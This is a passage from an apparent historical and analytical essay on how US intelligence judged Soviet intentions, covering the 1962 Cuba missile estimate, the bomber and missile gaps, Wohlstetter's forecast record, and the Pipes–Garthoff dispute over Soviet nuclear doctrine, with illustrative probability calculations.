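At least one senior official had expected this. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, told a group of the president's advisers on 10 August that he believed the Soviets would take the risk. The State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20* urged second thoughts about the new estimate on similar grounds. It argued that a base in Cuba would give the Soviets something valuable to trade in other disputes, so they might take an unexpected risk to get one. This was also an argument about intent, and it differed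 from the estimate mainly in its assessment of how much the Soviets stood to gain.

### Kent's defence

Kent, whose board had produced the estimate, accepted that it was wrong but denied that his analysts had been careless. They had no information that Moscow had decided to send missiles, and no evidence that any were moving to their sites. The CIA's inspector general later searched more than a thousand reports from the six months before the missile sites were photographed and found eight that might have referred to offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, but all of them arrived after the estimate was finished. Aerial photographs taken in September showed no missile sites and repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

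That is a good answer to the charge that the analysts ignored evidence, but the lack of reports should not have reassured them much, because a government shipping missiles in secret tries to prevent such reports. Suppose an analyst had put the chance that missiles were coming at 10 per cent. Suppose he also thought there was an 80 per cent chance of hearing nothing by mid-September if they were coming, and a 95 per cent chance if they were not. Hearing nothing should then have lowered his estimate only to about 9 per cent. The analysts' confidence in their conclusion must therefore have come almost entirely from their reading of Soviet policy.

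Kent wrote that his analysts had missed the Soviet missiles in Cuba because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." The Soviets had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro. Kent thought analysts could usually predict a foreign leader who was sane, had to discuss his decisions with others, understood his country's interests and was well informed. They would probably fail when such a leader did something that looked suicidal.

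Kent also claimed a kind of vindication. Khrushchev's agreement on 28 October to remove the missiles showed that the Soviets had misjudged the United States, while Kent's analysts had judged the American mood correctly. But the estimate was supposed to predict what the Soviets would do, and for that the analysts needed to know how the risk looked from Moscow. Their accurate view of American opinion was little help with that.

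In *The Perils of Analysis* (2007), Michael Douglas Smith's main criticism is that Kent's article gives no sign that anyone tested the assumption that Moscow understood American anger. Kent knew about mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that an adversary reasons as one's own side would, and said that his experts tried to think like Soviet leaders. Smith replies that the leader they imagined was in effect a Western decision-maker who spoke Russian. The estimate correctly identified Khrushchev's main motive, his fear that the United States would invade Cuba, but misjudged what he would do because of it. He calculated that the United States would not dare to invade once the missiles were ready to fire.

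Kent guessed in 1964 that American setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos might have persuaded the Soviets that the United States was losing its resolve. According to the historical work that Smith cites, Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive. So even with hindsight, Kent probably misread Khrushchev's view of America when he explained the mistake.

Smith recommends that analysts list their assumptions and check them. He suggests that doing so in 1962 might have led Washington to tell Moscow plainly how it felt about Castro, but concedes that it might not have changed the prediction about Khrushchev. The assumption that failed is also easier to identify once the missiles have been found. Still, Kent's own article contains evidence that analysts could have examined it. Kent wondered whether Soviet leaders trusted stolen documents over their ambassador's reports, and proposed asking defectors,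 which the agencies could have done before September 1962.

Kent argued more persuasively against the alternatives. Analysts could have said only that the Soviets might do this or that, which would have been useless to planners. Or they could have reported the worst that the Soviets were capable of, whether or not it served Soviet aims. Kent expected readers of such warnings to either stop listening or take fright and choose a bad policy. He was also sceptical of red teams, groups told to play the enemy. One intelligence service had staffed a mock Kremlin with former Communists, who soon produced perfect Marxist solutions that no Soviet leader would have considered.

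Smith notes that since at least the mid-1990s, senior policymakers have increasingly asked analysts to set out unlikely but serious possibilities alongside the main forecast. This avoids both faults Kent feared, if the analysts say how unlikely each possibility is. The September estimate had already done some of this by naming the missiles and explaining why they would matter.

### What kind of failure it was

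Khrushchev had already decided to send missiles by 19 September. Kent dated the decision to the winter or early spring and wrote that his analysts were drafting the estimate months later. The plan was therefore a secret that the agencies failed to discover.

In September, analysts needed to find out about a decision Khrushchev had already made, one that required ships, crews and building sites. The U-2 photographs settled the question in a day, though no photograph could have revealed a choice he had yet to make. Kent's defence often reads as though the plan had been a mystery. He wrote that no method could tell exactly when an enemy was about to make a dramatically wrong decision. That fairly describes the problem analysts would have faced the previous autumn, before Khrushchev had chosen.

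In September, it was a mystery whether Khrushchev would keep the missiles in Cuba if the United States found them and demanded their removal. His decision depended on what President Kennedy did, and Kennedy had not decided what to do either.

If the missiles were a secret, even a fairly small chance of them was a reason to search harder, and analysts could have specified in the estimate what to look for. But more searching could not have revealed how Khrushchev would respond to an American demand. Analysts could only have described what his response would depend on.

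### Rosato and his critics

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that neither a great power's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. By intentions he means its plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He gives a shorter version of the argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief from May 2015.

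Rosato argues that governments have to infer another state's plans, because only a handful of people know them and those people can keep quiet or lie. Knowing a state's goals does not always reveal its plans, because a state that only wants security may seek it through peace or by destroying its rivals. The Cuba estimate illustrates this problem, although Rosato does not use it in the brief. American analysts knew that the Soviets wanted to protect Castro, but wrongly concluded that they would do it with defensive weapons.

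In his view, behaviour is not much better as evidence of intentions. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove their intentions, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 governments could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Past conduct is informative only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same conditions at home and abroad. Even if a state can establish another's present plans, it cannot know the other's future plans, because leaders change their minds or are replaced.

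Some of these steps are weaker than others. Rosato argues that democracies are no more peaceful than other states, and so rejects the idea that they have peaceful intentions. Even if that is true, it does not refute the narrower and better-known claim that democracies rarely fight one another. He also concludes from uncertainty about intentions that great-power conflict in Asia "is destiny", which requires the further premise that states unsure of each other will prepare for the worst. This conclusion is also a confident forecast of what two governments will do in given circumstances, which makes it an estimate of intention in the conditional sense. Rosato could reply that he infers it from their situation, not their private plans, but an intelligence analyst could do the same.

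In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato tests the argument on periods when great powers supposedly trusted each other, including Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, and the two superpowers from 1985 to 1990. He finds that each side remained acutely uncertain and competed for security. The cases are well chosen because they should be the hardest for his theory to explain. However, they mainly test whether governments became confident, and a government can learn a good deal about an adversary's intentions and still be worried.

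*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) responded to Rosato's article. His critics argue, roughly, that states do not need certainty about intentions and need only revise their probabilities as evidence arrives. Kydd had earlier argued that the Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe under Gorbachev led American leaders to revise their view of Soviet aims. Rosato may be right that those leaders were still uneasy in 1990, even if they were much less uneasy than in 1985, as Kydd's account suggests.

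Whether such a revision matters depends on the stakes. Suppose a defence programme costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if a rival attacked. The programme is worth buying if the chance of attack is above 10 per cent. Evidence that lowers the chance from 30 to 5 per cent should therefore change the decision, even though the government is still not certain. If the loss would be 1,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and the same evidence should not change the decision. Rosato's pessimism is therefore most reasonable where a mistake could destroy the state, and much less so in ordinary disputes.

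The two sides also disagree about whether many weak clues add up to strong evidence. In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of the same book, Rosato rejects the argument that they do. The optimists are right if the clues are independent. An analyst who starts with a 20 per cent chance of hostility and finds five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, should raise the estimate to about 65 per cent. If one cause produced all five clues, as in the example of the Chinese roads, the estimate should rise only to about 27 per cent. A government that wants to hide its plans will try to produce many consistent clues from a single deception.

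Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that states can signal peaceful aims, at least probabilistically, but that this is harder than convincing an opponent that they will fight. One reason is that a rising state may behave well only because others still constrain it, and may stop once it is stronger.

The same worry appears in current arguments about China. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) debate how to read China's official statements. One objection is that China's tolerance of risk has risen as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have stayed the same. If so, an accurate account of its goals from ten years ago would be a poor guide to what it would do today.

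### What this means for estimates

If Rosato is right, analysts should rarely tell a government with confidence that a great power is peaceful, especially when the estimate covers several years. His argument applies equally to confident claims of hostility, since a peaceful state may also hide its plans or act aggressively to deter others. It does not justify leaving intent out of estimates, because Rosato accepts that evidence can reduce uncertainty about intentions, though only marginally, and a government that cannot prepare for every rival has to choose which ones to prepare for.

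The critics' position is harder for analysts to apply, because they have to give a probability and revise it. Many officials and scholars think it is better to stick to the facts than to debate judgments that will often be wrong. Friedman (2014) disagrees, arguing in *War and Chance* that people can assess subjective probabilities in foreign policy coherently and usefully. The case for doing so seems strong for near-term questions about plans already under way, because such plans require preparations that analysts may be able to see. It is weaker for decisions many years off, because leaders not yet in office may make them.

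In September 1962, US intelligence agencies could have kept their judgment that missiles in Cuba were unlikely and still told readers that it rested on an untested belief about how Soviet leaders read American opinion, that the lack of reports proved little, and that it was worth photographing the island again soon.

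## Weapons counts as evidence of Soviet aims

Photographs could settle the question in Cuba because the missiles were already there. Most American estimates of Soviet forces, like the bomber estimate of March 1956, projected several years ahead, so analysts needed more than a count of existing weapons.

### How analysts forecast a force

Analysts forecasting the size of Soviet forces used the weapons they had observed as a rough minimum and what Soviet factories could produce in the time available as a maximum. The two were usually far apart. To choose a figure between them, analysts had to assume how large a force Soviet leaders thought they needed. The agencies called this the Soviet "requirement."

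The number of missiles a planner needs depends heavily on what they are for. Suppose, with invented figures, that he wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 air bases, and that each missile has an even chance of destroying the base it is aimed at. Three missiles per base give only an 87.5 per cent chance, so he needs four, or 200 in all. If better missiles each have a 70 per cent chance, two per base are enough and he needs only 100. If he only wants to be able to retaliate against 20 cities, 40 might be enough. An industry that could build 500 missiles could supply any of these forces, so an analyst cannot tell from its capacity which one to expect.

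The agencies called their judgment of Soviet goals the "critical feature" of a February 1960 estimate, since published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. They calculated that 400 to 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably let the Soviets inflict severe damage on American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. But building that force would take a crash programme, and the agencies saw no sign of one. The Soviets would also still face retaliation. The agencies concluded that the Soviets were probably aiming for a smaller force, large enough to deter the United States and to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent.

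The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He agreed with his colleagues about what Soviet industry could produce, but he thought Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority." The forecasts of ICBMs on launchers were:

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Mid-1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 | at least 350 |
| Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 | 880 |

The two views barely differ for 1961, but by 1963 the Air Force figure is more than 40 per cent above the top of the majority's range. The Air Force also rated the Soviet missile as more accurate and reliable than the majority did, which should have reduced the number the Soviets needed to hit a given set of targets. The difference in assumed aims must therefore account for the whole gap, and probably more.

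### The bomber gap

At an air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, after allowing for aircraft out of service, estimated that the Soviet Union might own 40. Those ten were probably the only Bisons that existed at the time, according to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

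Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff, compares such forecasts with the outcomes. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. In 1954 the Soviet air force had never refuelled an aircraft in flight. The agencies nevertheless expected it to have 850 tankers by 1959 to refuel medium bombers on their way to America, but it acquired about 70.

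A miscount of 30 aircraft cannot explain an error of several hundred. The larger mistake was to assume that the Soviets wanted an intercontinental bomber fleet because the Americans had one. Soviet air forces had mostly supported armies, and Soviet leaders apparently never thought the Bison good enough. By the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on missiles.

American U-2s flew over the Soviet Union five times in June and July 1956. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers, and the photographs proved it wrong, as CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* recounts. CIA analysts also studied the aircraft factories. Forecasts of future bomber numbers fell more slowly than the count of existing ones. In November 1957 the agencies still expected the Soviets to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959, and they cut this to between 100 and 150 only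 in the next year's estimate. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, a White House aide, compares the two forecasts. By the second, about two years after the first flights, the agencies had concluded that Moscow had probably decided against a rapid build-up with its existing bombers.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December the agencies forecast up to 500 operational Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. Garthoff gives the actual number in 1961 as four.

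The agencies knew a good deal about the missile itself because they could monitor the test range. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, preserved in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Kent wrote that they were on "reasonably firm ground" about testing and performance, but he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal." He said that they would have declined to give numbers for a less important weapon. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 ranged from 50 missiles on launchers (Army and Navy) through 150 (CIA) to 200 (Air Force).

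Even good evidence from the test range could support opposite conclusions. The Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets had finished developing the missile and were deploying it. CIA, Army and Navy analysts correctly thought the program had run into trouble.

Analysts had also found no firm evidence of deployment, but decided that this did not rule it out. This was reasonable while they could see so little of the country. If the Soviets had 160 launchers in 20 groups of eight, and American cameras had covered 5 per cent of the likely areas, analysts would almost certainly have found five groups or fewer, so they could have learned very little from that result. With half the likely areas covered, and each group equally likely to be in view, the chance of finding so few falls to about 2 per cent. By September 1961 the agencies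 believed that they had good coverage of more than half the likely areas, and they had five confirmed or possible groups. The real sites were not scattered at random, so the 2 per cent is only a guide, but a large hidden force had become very unlikely.

That month the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Much of the new coverage came from the Corona satellite, which first flew successfully in August 1960 (*CORONA*). Garthoff gives satellite photography most of the credit, while CIA (1975) also credits spies and intercepted communications.

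The agencies wrongly assumed that a government with a working ICBM would build it quickly and in large numbers, since it had so much to gain. Around 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. That decision is weak evidence of how hostile they were. The agencies continued to believe that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as feasible, and they were eventually proved right.

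Joseph Alsop, the columnist who coined the phrase "missile gap," complained in a comment printed with the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974) that from 1958 the agencies had gradually changed the basis of their estimates from Soviet capabilities to Soviet intentions. He wrote that about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap by October 1960, and that President Eisenhower's refusal to spend more on defence was therefore like playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded.

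The comparison wrongly treats the share of analysts who hold a view as the probability that it is true. It also leaves out that a real gap would have destroyed the United States only if Moscow had chosen to attack and succeeded. If the chance of a gap was 30 per cent and the chance of a successful attack given a gap was 10 per cent, the chance of destruction was 3 per cent. Alsop could still reply that 3 per cent is too much when a government can afford to insure against it. But the change he deplored had made the forecasts more accurate.

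### Too few missiles

While the agencies were overestimating Soviet ICBMs, they underestimated the weapons aimed at Europe and Asia. They expected the Soviet force of medium jet bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that. In 1960 they estimated that the Soviet Union required 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the force reached 709. Garthoff attributes these errors largely to mirror-imaging. American analysts called these weapons "peripheral" because they could not reach the United States, but from Moscow's perspective NATO's nuclear forces were close by.

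The ICBM forecasts then became too low as well. Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. In March 1963 the agencies reported in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that they had no evidence the Soviets were trying to match the American number of intercontinental weapons. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said much the same publicly in 1965. The force then grew to 570 launchers by mid-1967 and about 1,450 in 1971.

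In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter argued that American forecasts had usually underestimated Soviet forces. He examined 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 onwards. The Soviet force was larger than the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases, and larger than the top of it in 42. Many critics of American defence policy had held the opposite view, that Washington habitually exaggerated Soviet forces and then armed against the exaggeration.

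For ICBMs, the midpoint of the forecast range averaged 67 per cent of the eventual force. That figure understates the error, because much of each force was already built or under construction when the secretary gave the forecast. If 600 launchers are already built or under way, a forecast of 800 against an eventual 1,200 is 67 per cent of the total but only a third of the increase (200 of 600). Wohlstetter found that forecast ICBM increases were in fact about a third of the actual ones. With satellites, estimates of launchers already started were only about 3 per cent too low, so most of the error lay in forecasting what the Soviets would start next.

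Wohlstetter attributed the forecasting errors to another kind of mirror-imaging. Many American strategists thought that about 200 missiles, enough to destroy an enemy's cities, would deter any attack, and they assumed that Moscow agreed. The Soviet force stood near that number in 1964 and 1965. When it kept growing, commentators took each pause in construction as a sign that it was levelling off, though bad weather or a change of model could also explain a pause. Only continued construction corrected the forecasts, and Wohlstetter saw no sign that forecasters learned steadily from their errors.

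### The replies to Wohlstetter

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, whose reply appeared with Wohlstetter's second article, said that hardly anyone believed American estimates were always too high. They described a more complicated pattern, in which Americans were slow to expect a Soviet invention, then too quick to expect mass production, then surprised by how long production lasted. They also accused Wohlstetter of counting launchers and ignoring quality. In the same years, officials had expected Soviet missiles to become accurate sooner than they did, and to carry several separately aimed warheads sooner as well.

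Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who was friendlier to Wohlstetter, gave an example of an even larger overestimate. He recalled that analysts in the early 1960s had expected the Soviets to deploy some 2,000 long-range and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range missile interceptors. By 1974 the Soviets had deployed fewer than 100 long-range ones and no identifiable short-range ones. Nitze thought the forecast had been reasonable. In his account, the United States fitted its missiles with multiple warheads partly to overwhelm the expected defences, and the Soviets then dropped a system that would no longer have worked. If he was right, the forecast failed partly because Washington acted on it. Garthoff similarly criticises the estimators for almost never considering that Soviet plans might depend on American ones.

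According to a blunter reply in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the estimated worst case. This is inconsistent with the 42 forecasts whose upper limits the Soviets exceeded, unless the threat includes accuracy, warheads and defences as well as launchers.

These replies do not refute Wohlstetter's finding about launchers, but the 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear. They cover four types of weapon over one decade, and a single mistaken belief, that Moscow would settle for a smaller force, could have produced most of the errors. The critics' examples show that the same officials overestimated other weapons, and Wohlstetter acknowledged that officials sometimes overestimate. The record therefore does not support adding a standard correction to every forecast.

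### What a weapon says about its purpose

Analysts also looked for signs of Soviet aims in the design of the nuclear force. A deterrent only has to survive an attack and destroy cities in return, while a force meant to win a nuclear war has to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch and limit the damage from the rest. Accurate missiles, spare missiles to reload the launchers, and shelters for the population therefore seemed to suggest that the Soviet Union aimed to win a nuclear war.

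Missile accuracy was hard to measure, and an estimate published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* says that analysts had relied considerably on "US analogy" to judge it. At the end of the 1950s they underestimated the accuracy of the first Soviet ICBMs. In 1970 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, warned that the large SS-9 missile might carry separately aimed warheads by mid-1971 and threaten American missile silos a few years later. Halperin and Stone noted that this had not happened, although by 1974 the Soviets were testing such warheads on newer missiles.

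The fear then grew into a fear of a "window of vulnerability," a period when a Soviet strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. Some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, according to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The mid-1970s rate of about 500 a year would have added only 5,000 in ten years. Podvig concludes that Washington seriously overestimated the force and that the window never existed.

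Even a correct measurement of Soviet weapons would have been weak evidence of Soviet aims. The United States was also improving the accuracy of its weapons and had always targeted Soviet military forces, yet most Americans thought of their arsenal as a deterrent. Similar Soviet capabilities were therefore probably about as likely if the Soviet Union wanted to deter an attack as if it had aggressive aims.

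The ability to reload launchers was also weak evidence of Soviet aims. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, which posed only a limited threat to American nuclear forces, and that these could probably fire again after some hours. Spare missiles are useful in a long war, but also to a country short of launchers. Because they can be used only if the launchers survive the first exchange, they might suggest that the Soviets planned to strike first, or just that they were optimistic about the launchers surviving.

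Shelters and air defences reduce the damage from retaliation, so they could make a war look winnable, but a government that expects to be attacked would build them too. McNamara also kept limiting damage to the United States among his objectives. Kyle Balzer, in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, notes that the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on long-range nuclear forces until the early 1960s, and connects its outlook to the German invasion of 1941. He also treats the defences of the 1970s as part of a posture for fighting a nuclear war. Fear of attack and such a posture can coexist, since a frightened government may plan in earnest to fight and survive. Team B would soon adopt the more threatening interpretation of several Soviet weapons, and both sides in that dispute also cited Soviet officers' writings on nuclear war.

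The way the Soviets deployed their weapons was often better evidence of their aims than the weapons' design. In the early 1970s they installed about 310 missiles that could reach America but oriented them towards targets around their own borders. Balzer adds that in the early Cold War the Soviets kept their nuclear forces at low readiness. They would have had to raise it before launching a surprise attack, so low readiness was good evidence against an attack in the near future, but it was little guide to their plans for later years.

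Even a correct count could mislead analysts about how Moscow would behave. In December 1960 Air Force intelligence warned that within 24 months Soviet leaders might sense an advantage and offer the United States a choice between war and backing down. A crisis did come within that period, in Cuba, but Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and Moscow backed down. An analyst who had known in 1961 that the Soviets had only four ICBMs might well have expected them to be cautious.

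## Soviet military writings as evidence of intent

Because weapons were uncertain evidence of Soviet aims, American analysts also studied what Soviet officers wrote about nuclear war. Many of them wrote that their side could win one. The historian Richard Pipes concluded that they meant it. Raymond Garthoff read much of the same literature and concluded that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence, in which each superpower holds back because the other could still destroy it in return. After the Cold War, interviews with retired Soviet officers and officials supported each man on some points.

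### The texts

The best-known text was *Military Strategy*, which a group of officers under Marshal Vasily Sokolovskii published in 1962 and revised twice that decade. They expected a war between the superpowers to be nuclear, thought the opening phase might decide the outcome, and wanted the country to prepare to win. Analysts also read *Military Thought*, the journal of the Soviet General Staff. Moscow classified most of its issues. The Hoover Institution describes the Soviet professional literature as voluminous and "dry as dust," and adds that few American researchers both knew Russian and wanted to sort through it.

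Soviet political leaders sounded quite different from the military writers. Khrushchev declared that war with capitalist states was no longer inevitable, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* recounts. His successor, Leonid Brezhnev, called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness," according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, and in 1982 he promised that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first.

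Soviet theorists reconciled a defensive policy with offensive war plans by dividing military doctrine into two sides. The Communist Party set the political side, which covered what wars were for and who would start them. The Party always described the Soviet Union as the defender. The military-technical side covered how to prepare for a war and fight it, and there officers favoured the offensive. A general could therefore write sincerely about crushing the enemy whether his government hoped to avoid a war or to start one.

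The official description of doctrine could also change easily. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* describes a Soviet work that had called the country's military doctrine "offensive." The second edition, which appeared after a party congress in 1981, called it "defensive." Western readers had reason to be suspicious of such an easy change. But former Soviet officers later said that at about that time political leaders gave up the option of striking first in a crisis, so the new word may have reflected a real decision.

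### Pipes's argument

Pipes, a Harvard professor who had led Team B the year before, published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in the magazine Commentary in July 1977. He began with the doctrine that officials in Washington had settled on in the 1960s, mutual assured destruction, which held that neither side would start a nuclear war because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. On this view, nuclear weapons could deter a war but not win one. Pipes later complained to WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that Americans had treated this as "a scientific axiom" and presumed that the Russians thought the same way.

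He argued that the axiom came out of American experience, since civilian scientists and economists had developed it in a rich, commercial country that saw war as a breakdown of normal life. In the Soviet Union, professional officers developed strategy. They followed the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, whom Lenin had admired, in treating war as a continuation of politics. They believed that nuclear weapons changed how a country would fight, but that it would still fight for political ends.

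Pipes also inferred that Soviet leaders would define unacceptable damage differently from Americans, because their country had lost about 20 million people in the Second World War and, by his count, perhaps 60 million in all to war, famine and purges since 1914. The inference is weak, because a government that remembers such losses may fear another war more than one that has been spared them.

Pipes then used the military writings to identify five elements of Soviet nuclear strategy:

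- pre-emption, or striking first when the enemy seems about to attack;
- superiority in the number of weapons;
- aiming at the enemy's weapons, which strategists call counterforce targeting;
- using all the armed services together;
- defending the country against retaliation.

He thought Soviet missile and civil defence programmes fitted this list. He concluded that the prospect of mutual destruction would not reliably deter leaders who did not believe in it, and that the United States had to make a Soviet victory impossible. In a talk that October, reported by The Harvard Crimson (1977), he predicted that the Soviet Union would surpass the United States in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

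Pipes's argument was about what Soviet leaders believed, so he did not have to show that they wanted a nuclear war. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986*, he described a Soviet drive for "global hegemony" that used political and economic instruments as well as armed force. Leaders who think they could win a war may take more risks in a crisis even if they would rather not fight.

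### Garthoff's reply

This dispute predates Pipes's article. Garthoff recalls that when the Air Force dissented from the agencies' view of Soviet aims in February 1960, its intelligence chief also wrote that Soviet forces were as likely to be meant for conquest as for anything else.

Garthoff had taken part in the negotiations that led to the 1972 arms control treaties, and he used *Military Thought* as well as public sources. He and Pipes debated each other in the journal *Strategic Review* in autumn 1982. Garthoff maintained that Soviet political and military leaders regarded a balance based on mutual deterrence as basically stable and as the best way to avert nuclear war. In his view, the political leaders had also disavowed military superiority, and Soviet weapons programmes were largely responses to American ones. He held that writings about how to fight belonged to the military-technical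 side of doctrine and described what the armed forces would do if deterrence failed.

Pipes held that political, institutional and technical pressures pushed the Soviet Union towards large offensive forces and away from mutual deterrence. He distrusted statements that Soviet leaders made for foreigners, with some reason. The Hoover Institution notes that from the late 1960s Moscow tried hard to convince Americans that it shared their strategic ideas. According to Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Garthoff relied mainly on open publications and conversations with Soviet diplomats to judge whether the Soviets accepted their own vulnerability. Diplomats negotiating an arms treaty had an obvious motive to sound reassuring.

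Some American analysts took a position between these two. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives*, American agencies agreed that Moscow had not accepted mutual assured destruction as a principle, but thought it recognised mutual deterrence as a present fact that would be hard to change. Fritz Ermarth, in CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, suggested that Soviet efforts to be able to survive and win a war might themselves deter one. A government can prepare to win because it thinks an enemy who expects to lose will not attack.

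### What writing about victory can prove

Armed forces everywhere plan to win, and an officer who wrote that his country was bound to lose the next war would probably not be promoted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state planning to start a war has a 95 per cent chance of producing a large literature on victory, and a state only preparing in case one comes has a 90 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so an analyst who began with a 10 per cent probability of aggression should raise it to about 10.5 per cent. A second shelf of similar books should barely change it. In a Cold War paper that appeared online in 2012, Friel accepted Pipes's reading of the doctrine but wrote that it did not necessarily mean that Moscow was planning an attack.

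The same books are much better evidence on whether Soviet strategists accepted mutual assured destruction. Strategists who accepted it would have had little reason to write at length about destroying enemy missiles and sheltering the population. An analyst might put the probability of such writing at 90 per cent if they rejected the idea and 30 per cent if they accepted it. The second figure is well above zero because American officers also planned to destroy Soviet weapons while their government talked of deterrence. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which would raise the probability that Soviet strategists rejected the idea from 50 to 75 per cent. Pipes's sources therefore supported his claim that the Soviets did not think like Americans much better than any claim that they were more likely to attack.

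His claim that they believed in victory is harder to test in this way. James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, told Hines he was unsure whether Soviet leaders believed their own "pep talk." A government that expects its soldiers to fight has reason to tell them they can win, whether or not it believes this. Classified writings are only slightly better evidence of belief. A secret journal is less likely than a public speech to contain lies meant for foreigners, but its readers are the officers whose morale matters most.

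Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, point out that the American nuclear war plan consistently included a pre-emptive option. The official history of the 1963 version defines this as launching on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack. A Soviet analyst with a copy of the plan could have listed nearly the same elements that Pipes found in Soviet writings.

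Almost all the Soviet officials Hines interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. They based this partly on the design of American missile silos. Soviet tests in the 1960s had shown that nuclear explosions at ground level could disable silos from as far as a kilometre away, and the General Staff assumed that American scientists knew this too. When satellite photographs showed American silos close together and lightly covered, it decided that the missiles could not survive an attack and must be for a first strike. This was the same mirror-imaging error that Pipes attributed to Americans. American planners actually preferred explosions in the air, partly because they wanted damage that a satellite could see.

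Soviet officials also cited Presidential Directive 59, in which President Carter changed the targets of American missiles in 1980. According to an account recorded by WGBH, the directive followed a review that, like Team B, found that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war. American officials leaked its main points to deter Soviet leaders by showing them that their own power was at risk. The Soviets understood it as a plan for a surprise attack on their leadership. If the account is right, an American interpretation of Soviet war-fighting doctrine helped produce a directive that the Soviets then misread in much the same way.

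### The interviews with former Soviet officials

Hines had been an American army officer and then a government analyst of Soviet strategy. From 1990 he interviewed retired Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials in Moscow. He and two colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, compared the interviewees' answers with American assessments in a study dated September 1995. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published the study in 2009. Hines used the same material in his doctoral thesis, which contains interviews with 22 people on the Soviet side and seven former American officials.

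The interviewer asked everyone the same questions where he could, spoke to people separately and avoided telling one what another had said. He returned to most of them over months or years. He also compared their answers with *Military Thought* and with lectures from the General Staff's academy, which an Afghan colonel had copied there between 1973 and 1975 and given to the United States in 1981.

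This is stronger evidence than the writings alone, but it has serious gaps. Hines could not get useful papers from the defence ministry or Central Committee archives for the years after 1960. The most important decision-makers, including Brezhnev and his defence ministers, were dead. Those still alive had lost the Cold War and may have wanted to seem sensible to an American visitor. They even disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed "Dead Hand," a system for launching missiles automatically if its leaders were killed. Two of Hines's sources said it had, and two said the military had rejected or halted it.

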